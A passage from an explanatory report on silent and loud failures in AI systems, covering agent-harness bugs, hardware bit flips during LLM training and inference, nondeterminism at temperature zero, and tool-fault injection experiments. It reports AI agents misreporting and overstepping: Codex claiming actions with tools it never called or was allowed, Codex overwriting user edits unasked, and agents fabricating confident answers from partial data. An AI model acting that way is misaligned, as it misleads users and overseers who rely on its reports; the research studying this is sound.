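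R23, who builds these systems, draws a distinction that matches the one between the execution boundary and the semantic layer, but this is one person's comment. Respondents judged how relevant the listed faults were, and the list came from repositories, so the survey could not measure how common semantic failures are.

### Bugs that depend on a model's response

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*. They studied bugs that appear only when a model responds in a particular way and the harness handles the response badly. They found 255 such bugs among 3,037 bug reports with enough discussion to analyze. The reports came from two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and from LangChain and CrewAI.

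In 108 of the 255 cases (42%), the agent appeared to work normally but produced a wrong result with no warning. It crashed in another 71. In the rest, it showed an error message instead of an answer (34), kept repeating an action (33) or hung (9). In one of the silent cases, Codex said it had started a program, opened a browser's developer tools and inspected a request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the log contained no calls to them.

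Whether a bug raised an error depended largely on whether the model's response was well formed. When the model failed to follow an instruction or made up a statement, the bug was silent in 72 of 87 cases (83%). Of the 168 cases with other triggers, such as unexpected tool arguments, responses in the wrong format and empty responses, only 36 (21%) were silent. This agrees with the benchmark results on structured output, where most wrong answers passed the format check.

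The harness also strongly affected how bugs showed up. In LangChain, 79% of the bugs were crashes, often because a parser raised an exception when it could not read the model's reply. In Codex, 68% were silent and only two of 82 were crashes. Similar model behavior can therefore cause a signaled failure in one product and an unsignaled one in another. When a model supplied unexpected tool arguments, LangChain usually crashed, whereas Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model, which retried, sometimes endlessly.

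The three studies of agent software give very different shares. The first two rows below are calculated from the studies' categories, which don't match exactly.

| Study | What it classified | Visible stop or error | Wrong behavior without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 352 symptoms in agent projects | 88% | 12% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 409 fixed bugs in frameworks | 66% | 28% |
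| Chen and colleagues | 255 bugs that depend on a model's response | 58% | 42% |

The share of bugs that raised no error is highest in the study that selected bugs based on the model's response. This supports both the claim that a learned component's failures seldom raise errors and the objection that most bugs in the surrounding software do raise them.

### Does detectability determine severity?

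*FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) classifies failures in gateways, programs that pass requests to several language-model providers. It sorts them by layer (network, streaming, session state, model behavior, or cost control) and by whether they are loud or silent. Loud failures show up in standard monitoring, for instance as an error code, while silent ones return a success code with the wrong content. Pandey and Singh leave out severity because they consider it nearly redundant given detectability.

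The catalog has only five cases. Three come from the issue tracker of one gateway, LiteLLM, and two from the researchers' own stress tests. The researchers rejected most of their dozens of candidates because they required a permanent public source and a full explanation of the mechanism. The five cases, three loud and two silent, are well understood but can't establish how the two properties are related in general.

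Pandey and Singh don't measure severity either. Their argument is that loud failures set off alarms and get fixed, while silent ones persist. But the total harm from a fault is roughly

harm per day × days until repair

and the argument concerns only the second factor. A silent fault that does almost no harm per day may still be minor after a year. A loud one can do great damage in an hour. One of their own loud cases is a counter that never falls after certain errors, so the gateway eventually refuses every request made with a customer's key.

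The Keras study provides a better test because all 77 of its bugs were silent by its definition. Tambon and colleagues rated each bug on a four-level scale, from effects on the display to effects on the model's results. They rated 13 of the 15 display bugs as low-impact, including one that printed hundreds of thousands of equals signs in place of a short progress bar. They gave 13 of the 23 calculation bugs the highest rating. Silence plausibly makes a fault last longer, but this wide variation shows that it is far from determining how severe the fault is.

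A silent error can also become detectable as it spreads. In one of the silent cases, a gateway gave the same number to the pieces of two simultaneous tool requests, so the receiving program joined them into one invalid text. No error appeared until the next turn of the conversation, when a parser rejected the text and developers looked for a network problem.

The model-behavior row of the catalog is empty because Pandey and Singh found no report of a model's misbehavior that met their criteria. They take this as evidence of how hard such failures are to document. The row is also empty because the criteria require a failure to be traced to a mechanism, which is rarely possible for a model's mistake in the way it is for a faulty counter.

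### Failures that nobody reports

People can report only the bugs they notice. Yu and colleagues describe failure analysis as a process that begins once a failure has been detected and uses engineers' incident reports as its input. Users notice a crash immediately, but they may never discover that a plausible answer is wrong.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let *u* be the true share of bugs that are silent, and let *r* be the chance that someone reports a silent bug divided by the chance that someone reports a visible one. The share of silent bugs among the reports is then

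*ur* / (*ur* + 1 − *u*)

Chen and colleagues observed that 42% of reported bugs were silent. If silent bugs are a third as likely to be reported as other bugs, their true share is 69%. If they are a tenth as likely, it is 88%. These values of *r*, the relative likelihood of reporting, are invented, and none of the studies measured it. It could exceed 1 for some bugs, since people may fix an obvious crash themselves without reporting it. For most wrong outputs, though, *r* is probably well below 1.

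Researchers' filters remove more of these failures. Tambon, Zhang and their colleagues kept only fixed bugs, Shah and colleagues used closed issues and accepted changes, and the GitHub issues in *When Agents Fail* (2026) were also closed. In Chen and colleagues' data, developers accepted a code change for only 14% of the bugs in which the model ignored an instruction or made something up, compared with 30% of the other bugs. Those two behaviors triggered 34% of all 255 bugs but only 19% of the bugs with an accepted change. A study of code fixes would leave out, for example, a user's complaint that Codex had overwritten edits without asking, which an OpenAI developer said had to be addressed "at the model level".

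Requiring a bug to be reproducible also excludes some real faults. If a model samples its outputs and goes wrong on one attempt in 20, it may work correctly when a developer tries it, and the developer may then close the report.

A count of bug reports is also a count of faults rather than failures. A missing package that stops an installation and a model that misreads thousands of invoices may each produce one report. The percentages in these studies therefore don't show how many of the failures users experience come with an error message.

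The German supplier's invoice would probably appear in none of these collections. The company might discover the overpayment when the supplier returned the money, and would then retrain the reader or add a check without opening a public issue. Records of production incidents can include such private cases, but only if someone notices them. Whether anyone notices can also depend on scale. The race condition in *FailureAtlas* that leaked text between sessions barely affected the consistency score with five simultaneous sessions, but the score fell to about 28% with 100.

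## Experiments with faults in hardware and training code

Bug reports leave out failures that nobody noticed. Fault injection avoids this problem because researchers introduce the fault themselves and know when it occurred. They can also run the same program without the fault and use that run as an oracle. By comparing the two runs, they can count the faults that had no effect and the wrong outputs that came with no warning.

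### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware returns a wrong result without reporting a problem. For example, a processor might multiply 2 by 3 and return 7, which the program then uses like any other number. In the 2004 vocabulary, the processor has a physical fault, and returning 7 is an unsignaled content failure.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) say in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that the usual cause of such corruption in large training runs is a hidden hardware defect that produces errors only under certain conditions or after long stress. Software beneath the model can also corrupt results, as a compiler bug did at Anthropic in 2025. Memory chips often store extra bits for error-correcting codes, the most common of which can correct one wrong bit and detect two. But Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent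 Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that these codes do not cover errors that arise during a calculation.

According to Ma and colleagues, Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model to silent data corruption. Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Meta's figure includes only traced corruption, so the true number may be higher.

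### Why the position of the bit matters

Researchers usually imitate corruption by flipping bits, and the effect depends heavily on which bit they flip. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its value is normally

(−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127)

The number 0.2 is 1.6 × 2⁻³, so its stored exponent is 124, or 01111100 in binary. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, describe a case in which a single flip changed the first of those eight bits from 0 to 1. The stored exponent became 252 and the value became 1.6 × 2¹²⁵, or about 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flipping other bits of the same number does much less:

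| Flipped bit of 0.2 | New value (calculated) |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.19999999 |
| Sign bit | −0.2 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.4 |
| Highest exponent bit | 6.8 × 10³⁷ |

The result also depends on the original number. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 3 into a number very close to zero and turns 1.5 into NaN ("not a number"). NaN is easier to detect than a valid number such as 6.8 × 10³⁷ because nearly any calculation that uses NaN also returns NaN.

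Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, give the general rule that flipping exponent bit *j*, counting from 0, multiplies the number by 2^(2^*j*) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same amount if the bit was 1. Gradients, the numbers a training program uses to adjust each weight, are usually tiny, so their high exponent bits are mostly 0 and flipping one can make a gradient enormous. Xia and colleagues therefore scale all the gradients up, which sets more of those bits to 1. A flip is then more likely to shrink a gradient, which does little harm.

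### A flipped bit while a model answers

Chai and colleagues flipped bits in the instructions that a graphics processor (GPU) executes while a language model produces an answer. They tested six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters and classified each fault by whether it left the output unchanged (a masked fault), caused a crash, or changed the output without a warning.

With one flipped bit, an average of 21.7% of runs crashed or gave a changed output. With eight, 85.6% did. If each fault acted independently, the second figure would be

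1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ ≈ 0.859

so the faults seem to have had little effect on one another. A separate test, with one fault per run, showed how the outcome depends on the bit:

| Position in a 32-bit register | Crash | Changed output, no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Bits 0–12 (lowest) | 17% on average | Under 1% |
| Bits 16–28 | 17–33% | 0.3–1.15% |
| Bit 30 (highest exponent bit) | 18–30% | Up to 24% |

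At most positions, a flipped bit was far more likely to crash the program than to change its answer, because the processor also calculates memory addresses and rejects any outside the permitted range. Like a schema, this check doesn't catch a wrong value within the permitted range. If the flipped bit produces such an address, the program reads or overwrites the wrong data and continues. Of the unsignaled changes that Chai and colleagues traced, 11% came from these address errors and 89% from wrong numerical values.

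Not all of these changes were failures, because Chai and colleagues counted any difference in the output's tokens, even if the answer's meaning stayed the same. *Not All Errors Are Equal* instead measured how many answers were right. It flipped one bit per run in three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters, on 13 kinds of task. The largest drop in accuracy was from 42.4% to 37.4%, on a set of programming problems, when a bit in a stored weight was flipped as the model began its answer.

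Small errors often disappear because later layers of the network rescale the values they receive and mix them with undamaged ones. Faults in the last three or four layers of these models did more harm than faults in the early and middle layers because few layers remained to absorb the error. Hardware faults sometimes made one model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, switch from English to Chinese, an error that no execution check would catch.

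*Not All Errors Are Equal* also tested computing the first token of each answer twice and starting again if the two differed. This caught 82% of the faults that reduced accuracy, and the first token took only 3.4% longer to arrive. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the stored context, which both computations then used, so the two tokens matched.

### Faulty processors during training

A fault during training can do more lasting damage because its effect stays in the weights. Ma and colleagues studied this with 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service for silent data corruption. They ran the same training on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, with every operation in the same order, so any difference had to come from the hardware.

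When the researchers trained a model from scratch, the loss on the faulty machines was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one, but the models' weights gradually diverged from those of the model trained on the healthy machine. They then fine-tuned an existing seven-billion-parameter model on sets of questions. Most of the resulting models were about as accurate as those trained on the healthy machine. On one set, CosmosQA, the healthy machine produced a model with 90.8% accuracy, while one faulty machine produced a model that got every question wrong. That model's loss had jumped near the end of training. The loss on two other machines had jumped similarly earlier in training, and their models recovered.

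Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, simulated faults to get the larger number of runs needed to estimate how often each outcome occurs. They trained small GPT-2 models 7,664 times on 16 GPUs, one of which had a simulated permanent defect. The defect corrupted from 0.1% to 100% of training steps. They judged each finished model by its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and treated a difference of up to 1% as normal variation.

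The results for the smaller of two models depended on the number format. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits per number, and FP8 uses eight. The last column gives the signaled share *s* from the earlier discussion of execution checks, counting each crashed run as a signaled failure.

| Format | Unchanged (calculated) | Worse or different, no crash | Crashed | Signaled share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
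| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% | 60% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 81% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% | 99% |

Most failures in this experiment were therefore signaled, even though Tyagi and colleagues had chosen only faults that the hardware would not detect. But a few of the unsignaled failures were severe. With FP16 and a defect active at every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, almost the same as the fault-free 28.54, but perplexity was above 192 in the worst 5% of runs.

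The "unchanged" runs may also include some damaged models. Tyagi and colleagues ran language tests on some of the larger models with near-normal perplexity and found that they still scored lower than fault-free models. If such damage is common, the signaled shares in the table are too high.

Choosing between BF16 and FP16 involves a trade-off. Tyagi and colleagues call BF16 more resilient because perplexity varies less among the models that finish training, but more BF16 runs crash. *Not All Errors Are Equal* ranks BF16 as the least resilient format for answering questions. BF16 has eight exponent bits and FP16 has five, so flipping the highest exponent bit can multiply a number by 2¹²⁸ in BF16 but only by 2¹⁶ in FP16. During training, a very large number often leads to NaN and a crash, which is easy to notice. A model answering a question may instead use the number and give a wrong answer.

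Safeguards can also hide errors. Training programs often limit the combined size of the gradients, ‖*G*‖, to some maximum *τ*. When ‖*G*‖ is larger than *τ*, they multiply every gradient by

*τ* / ‖*G*‖

Altenbernd and colleagues found that a flipped bit could make the gradient's norm, ‖*G*‖, infinite. The factor that scales the gradient then becomes zero, so the model learns nothing from that step, and training continues without an error message. When many processors train a model together, one corrupted gradient could waste all their work for that step.

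A fault's initial effect on the loss is a poor guide to its lasting damage. Xia and colleagues corrupted different parts of two small models at 1% of training steps. Among faults in the forward calculation, those in the "queries" and "keys", the values used to calculate how much attention each word gives to the others, caused the most lasting damage. Yet these faults barely changed the loss at first. The model converts the scores calculated from queries and keys into shares between 0 and 1, so even a huge wrong score becomes an ordinary-looking number. The model then attends to the wrong words, and training adjusts the weights accordingly. Faults in several other parts changed the loss much more at first, but the effect faded.

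Recomputing the affected steps can undo much of this damage if the program detects the fault in time. Altenbernd and colleagues injected a fault about once every 100 steps, lasting up to five steps, into models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After 10,000 steps, the models were only as good as undamaged ones had been 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. When the program checked for sudden jumps in its updates and recomputed suspicious steps, the final loss returned to normal and training slowed by about 1%. A real defect might still be active during the recomputation, but the injected fault never was.

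### How realistic the injected faults are

All of these results, except those from the 15 faulty machines, depend on how well the injected faults imitate real ones. Tyagi and colleagues warn that arbitrary bit flips would give misleading results. They took their error patterns from simulations of a GPU's circuits, in which one defect could corrupt a small square of neighboring results or a whole row. Chai and colleagues flipped bits at random, which imitates errors caused by a stray particle better than those caused by a worn-out circuit.

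The location of real faults is also uncertain. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults only into matrix multiplications, which take up much of the running time. But they note that Ma and colleagues mostly failed to detect real corruption by checking matrix multiplications, which suggests that the defects were elsewhere. The studies also disagree about faults in the forward calculation, which produces the model's predictions. Altenbernd and colleagues found that these faults did little lasting harm, while Tyagi and colleagues found them among the most damaging. The choice of fault may explain this disagreement.

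The fault rates are unrealistic too. Altenbernd and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test because one fault per 100 steps is far more than companies report. The experiments can still show how an error spreads, but the percentages in the tables are not estimates of how often commercial models fail in these ways.

Studying even a real fault can change how often it causes errors. One of the faulty machines made errors at every step when Ma and colleagues compared it with a healthy machine once per step, but rarely made any when they compared the two after every part of the calculation. The extra comparisons left the processors less busy, which apparently removed the stress that activated the fault.

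### Faults planted in training programs

A fault can also be in the code or data that developers use to train a model. Researchers study such faults with mutation testing, which Yu and colleagues class as a software form of fault injection. The researchers deliberately make a small change to a program, called a mutation, and check whether the tests detect it. If the tests don't, they would probably also miss a similar accidental fault.

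DeepCrime, a tool that Nargiz Humbatova, Gunel Jahangirova and Paolo Tonella published in 2021, deliberately introduces faults, called mutations, into neural networks. It offers 24 kinds of mutation based on studies of real faults, such as giving some training examples the wrong labels or replacing the loss function. It makes each change before training, so the fault affects the weights as a real one would.

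For most conventional programs, one run of each version is enough, because the original always gives the same output. But two training runs of an unchanged program usually produce different models, because the initial weights and data order are random. A small fall in accuracy might be due to chance, so DeepCrime trains each version several times and counts a mutation as detected only if the difference is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

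The figures from Altenbernd and colleagues show why this is necessary, although their faults were in hardware. Across ten random starting points, the loss was 4.30 ± 0.006 without faults and 4.33 ± 0.018 with a fault in one step out of 100. If the figures after the ± are standard deviations, a standard test gives

*t* = (4.33 − 4.30) / √(0.018²/10 + 0.006²/10) ≈ 5

which is very unlikely to arise by chance. With only one run of each kind, the faulty one would have looked better about 6% of the time. With a fault in one step out of 1,000, the loss was 4.30 ± 0.003, so the test would find nothing.

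A failure to detect a planted fault may also be due to the test data. Suppose the invoice reader's developers delete the 50 invoices with decimal commas from its training set, and the reader then misreads every such invoice instead of 60% of them. Only 0.1% of the test invoices have a decimal comma, so overall accuracy falls by 0.04 percentage points. If accuracy varies by 0.1 points (one standard deviation) between training runs, the developers would need about

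*n* = 7.84 × 2 × 0.1² / 0.04² ≈ 98

runs of each version to detect the change reliably. A separate test on invoices with decimal commas would show accuracy falling from 40% to zero, and a few runs would be enough. The planted fault would then have told them that their usual test data were inadequate.

Ma and colleagues compared training runs that were identical except for the fault. This is a more sensitive test of whether a fault changed the model, but it does not show whether the change matters. On CosmosQA, models from all but one of the faulty machines gave answers that differed from the healthy model's by no more than the difference caused by reshuffling the training data.

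### Different answers at temperature zero

A language model's temperature setting controls how random its choice of words is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should give the same output every time, but in practice it often doesn't. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by a company that sells a code-editing model, gives a figure of 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs.

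The underlying cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1000 and rounds 1008 to 1010. The order of addition therefore affects the result, and a language model performs a very large number of additions.

In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that the order varied mainly because the load on the server varied. Many engineers had assumed that the cause was the GPU running many operations at once, which finish in an unpredictable order. In passages quoted by Willison (2025), the company pointed out that the calculation usually contains no step whose result depends on which operation finishes first.

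A server groups requests from different users into batches and processes each batch together. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the GPU divides up its sums differently depending on the batch size. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. If the two most probable tokens are almost tied, this can change which one comes first, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation can be deterministic for a given batch but not "batch-invariant", because a request's output can still depend on the other requests in its batch.

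*DiFR* (2025) describes another cause, which occurs in models that send each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks, called experts. Because each expert has limited capacity, other users' requests can affect which experts process a token.

Thinking Machines rewrote the main GPU routines so that batch size no longer affected the output. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the new routines gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs but reduced the number of requests the server could handle by about 61.5%. Another team later cut that loss to about 34%. *LLM-42* lowers the overhead by checking and repeating work only for requests that need a reproducible answer. *DiFR* notes that identical results still require the same model, software and type of hardware.

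Part of the apparent randomness of language models thus comes from the way servers carry out arithmetic. It resembles an elusive fault because it depends on outside requests that a developer cannot see or easily recreate. Whether to call it a fault is debatable, since every sum is correct to within normal rounding and both answers may be acceptable.

A model's output at temperature zero can still vary with the server's load. Removing this variation would let developers reproduce a mistake whenever they liked, although it would not make the model more accurate. They could also treat any remaining difference between two runs at temperature zero as a sign of faulty hardware.

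## Experiments with faults in the tools that agents use

An agent gets most of its information about a task from tools, which are programs it can call to read a file, query a database or book a flight. A tool's failure is an external fault for the agent. The agent may work around it, tell the user that it could not finish, or base an answer on the bad result. Researchers can study these responses with fault injection, as they do for hardware.

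### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared tool failures that come with an error message to failures that do not. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark whose simulated tools keep track of their own state. If an agent moves a file or buys a share, the program behind the tool records the change. Kraishan placed a layer of software between the agent and its tools, which could cause one of four faults in a run:

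- a timeout;
- a missing tool, which the layer reported as unavailable;
- a renamed parameter, so that the tool rejected the agent's call;
- a corrupted value, where the call succeeded but the layer changed the result, for example by moving a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

The first three faults return an explicit error. The fault occurred once per run, typically around the third step, and left the tools' records intact so that the agent could still finish the task. Six models attempted every task twice under each fault and twice without one, for a total of 1,440 runs. Another 480 runs tested a different prompt. In 226 of the 1,920 runs, the agent never made a call that would have triggered the fault, and Kraishan excluded those runs.

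To decide whether an agent had noticed a problem, a language model read one tool call, its result and the agent's next message, without knowing whether there had been a fault. It judged the runs without a fault in the same way, at their midpoint. Kraishan also coded a random sample by hand, and on the 92 runs that both had coded, person and model agreed 85.9% of the time. Two coders agree partly by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

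*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.69, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement. A kappa of 0.69 is good enough to compare conditions but leaves some doubt about single runs. An earlier scheme with a third category, for agents that noticed an anomaly and explained it away, had a kappa of only 0.47, so Kraishan dropped it.

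| What the tool returned | Runs | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

The three explicit faults gave almost identical rates (91.6%, 91.2% and 91.2%), although each calls for a different response. Timeouts and corrupted values occurred at the same median step, so timing does not explain the gap between them.

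The 26.8% in the last row would be a heavy load of false alarms for a deployed detector. It also means that the 58.8% overstates how often agents caught the corruption. Suppose agents would have reported a problem in 26.8% of those runs anyway. Among the remaining runs, the share in which the wrong value made the difference is then

(0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) ≈ 0.44

The same calculation for explicit errors gives 0.88.

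An agent may miss an error because nothing it has seen contradicts the wrong value, as might happen with a share price that is 30% too high. It could spot other errors, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity. Kraishan's figures do not separate the two cases.

### Reasoning models and recovery

The six models formed three pairs, each from one model family: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without a thinking phase, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. One model in each pair was a reasoning model, which generates lengthy reasoning before it answers. Across 450 matched pairs of runs, the reasoning models treated a bad result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the other models, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two kinds of model recovered about equally often.

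Three pairs are too few to establish a general property of reasoning models. The difference in noticing was clearest for Qwen, at 16.6 points. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. The coding may also have contributed, because it relied on what agents said. If a reasoning model spotted a problem while deliberating and changed its plan without saying why, it would count as having missed the problem, which would fit both results.

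Kraishan counted a run as recovered if the tools' final state exactly matched the state that the same model reached on the same task without a fault. This is a demanding test for a system that samples its outputs. Two runs without a fault matched only 63.3% of the time, so that figure is the baseline. Recovery was 59.6% after a timeout, 59.2% after a renamed parameter and 60.4% after a corrupted value, all within the normal variation between runs. Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%.

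The figure for corrupted values leaves out the most likely harm, which is that the agent passes a wrong value on to the user. If an agent reads a wrong fuel level and repeats it, the answer is wrong but the tools' state is still correct. A score based on the final state cannot detect this unsignaled content failure.

Noticing a fault did not clearly help agents recover. They recovered in 55.6% of the runs in which they noticed a problem and 55.7% of the others. These figures combine different types of fault. Kraishan found that noticing was associated with better recovery after controlling for the type of fault, but the association was no longer statistically significant after also controlling for differences between models.

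### Warnings in the prompt

In the extra 480 runs, Kraishan added a line to the two Claude models' prompt asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The line made no measurable difference. Three other experiments with prompts had mixed results.

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models arithmetic problems and the output of a broken calculator, which might return 21, 205 or −25 for (2 + 3) × 5. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it. They did far worse with the broken calculator than with none. Sun and colleagues then added a short disclaimer that the tool could be wrong.

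Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested nine newer models on ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks with simulated tools. Each fault is explicit or implicit, and either transient, meaning that a retry works, or permanent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when there were no faults, 49% with explicit transient faults and under 6% with implicit transient ones. The researchers also used a longer prompt to warn the agents that tools might fail, tell them to check that values were reasonable and fields were present, and advise them to stop and report the problem if no available tool could complete a step.

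In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) told agents to report when data was unavailable and never to state a value they had not obtained from a tool.

The table gives one result from each experiment for faults that raise no error. In the last row, a lower figure is better.

| Study | Measure | Usual prompt | With the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Correct answers by GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step with a broken calculator | 46% | 81% |
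| Kraishan | Corrupted values that the two Claude models noticed | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed despite an implicit transient fault | 5.8% | 27.8% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Runs with partial data that ended in a made-up answer | 38% | 40% |

Kraishan suggests that a model can judge a single output on request more easily than it can doubt a result in the middle of a task. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in ToolMaze were also in the middle of a task. It probably matters more whether the agent has anything to compare the result with. A model can check the answer to (2 + 3) × 5 by working it out itself, and many of the corrupted results in ToolMaze are obviously wrong, such as a negative number of items in stock. But a table with half its rows missing looks like a complete, shorter table, and an instruction to be honest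 does not help an agent that has no reason to think anything is missing.

The prompt that Zhu and colleagues used was also much more specific than Kraishan's single line. Some of its benefit may come from its advice to stop and report, which the benchmark counted as the correct response to some permanent faults. This would not explain the gain with transient faults. Not every model benefited. MiniMax-M2.7 completed 9.5% of the tasks with implicit transient faults under the usual prompt and 9.3% under the longer one. Even with the longer prompt, the nine models' recovery rate was 37 percentage points lower for implicit faults than for explicit ones.

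When Sun and colleagues asked models only to accept or reject the calculator's output, warnings made the smaller models reject many correct results as well.

### Partial data and confident wrong answers

Kaynar and colleagues' experiment is the most useful for judging whether failures are signaled, because they graded the agents' answers. Four models worked on 30 tasks with real files and databases and a local web server, under nine types of fault, for a total of 2,100 runs. A stronger model compared each answer with the known correct one. It marked an answer as fabricated if the answer stated a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that it could not get the data or gave no result.

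In the 2004 vocabulary, a fabricated answer is an unsignaled content failure and an honest failure is roughly a signaled one. The signaled share *s* is the number of honest failures divided by the total number of failures. The table shows five of the nine faults.

| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated | Signaled share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% | 86% |
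| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% | 84% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% | 63% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63% |
| Partial data | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% | 37% |
| All nine types | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% | 68% |

Agents that were denied permission almost never finished the task, but they usually said so. More runs succeeded when agents received partial data, but most of the failures came with no warning. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

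A follow-up test supports the view that the content of the response causes this difference. The researchers kept the tool and the point of injection the same and changed only the response. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial. For the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between partial data and a denial was only about four percentage points.

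More accurate agents do not necessarily signal more of their failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly at similar rates (62.9% and 67.6%), but about half of Claude Haiku's failures were fabrications, compared with a sixth of DeepSeek's.

Kaynar and colleagues also ran the agents without letting them reason in writing before each action. The share of correct answers stayed the same, but fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, replacing honest failures. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models notice less. However, Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning from the same models, while Kraishan compared separately trained or configured models that could all write something between calls. Both results could be true if a little written reasoning helps and long deliberation adds nothing more.

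Gupta (2026) ranks the faults differently in *ReliabilityBench*, concluding that rate limits, where a service refuses requests that arrive too quickly, do the most damage. The benchmark injects faults at random into simulated tools for scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping. Its agents used two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses and 93.75% with rate limits.

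With 80 runs per fault, these percentages amount to one, two and five failures. A split as uneven as one against five would arise by chance about 20% of the time, so the ranking is unreliable. Gupta also judges success by the final state, such as whether a booking exists. Like Kraishan's recovery score, this measure misses wrong statements to the user, which were the main harm from partial data in the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues.

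### How scoring, tools and models limit the results

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, shows how much can depend on the scoring. The tool worked, but software altered the agent's first request after the model had written it, for example by replacing London with Manchester. The tool correctly answered the altered request. Gurram compared 1,085 such runs with unaltered runs of the same model on the same task.

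The tools were deterministic, so a program could compute the correct result for each task and check the agent's answer against it. By this measure, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the runs where the altered call went through and no call failed a format check, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for an agent to notice the wrong city and ask again.

A panel of three language models judged the same pairs of runs and put the increase at only 2.5 points. Their reference texts, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", described the task without giving the answer, so the judges could not tell a right temperature from a wrong one. A simple word comparison even showed slightly fewer errors with the fault than without it.

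Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed almost unaffected by the altered requests because it made no tool call in 165 of its 175 runs with a fault, which usually left nothing to alter. It often wrote a request and an invented final answer in the same message, and the harness accepted the answer without running the request. Gurram replaced an earlier analysis, in which the model had appeared to reject 95% of the bad requests, after finding that it mostly measured whether a model called its tools at all.

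Simulated tools can also limit how agents respond to a fault. Kaynar and colleagues used a real file system, where an agent can sometimes repair the problem by changing a file's permissions. They blocked such repairs in the main experiment. When they allowed them, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers after a denied permission rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B reached only 4.2%. A simulated tool that returns a fixed error message would have hidden this ability.

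Most of the models in these experiments are small or old, and even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Zhu and colleagues tested, are no longer the strongest available. Newer models may well handle faults better, but perhaps not by as much as their general progress suggests. Among six open models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in completing tasks without faults, but only 4.9 points in recovering from faults. This trend is rough because the six models come from several families that differ in more than size.

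Most of these experiments also inject one fault per run, and the researchers choose how often each type occurs. An overall rate such as the 17.3% of fabricated answers therefore depends on the mixture. If nine faults in ten were timeouts and the tenth was partial data, the rates in the table would give

0.9 × 14.7% + 0.1 × 38.3% ≈ 17%

Reversing the proportions gives 36%. Neither mixture comes from a real deployment, and these experiments do not measure how often deployed tools fail in each way.

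### Diagnosing injected faults from telemetry

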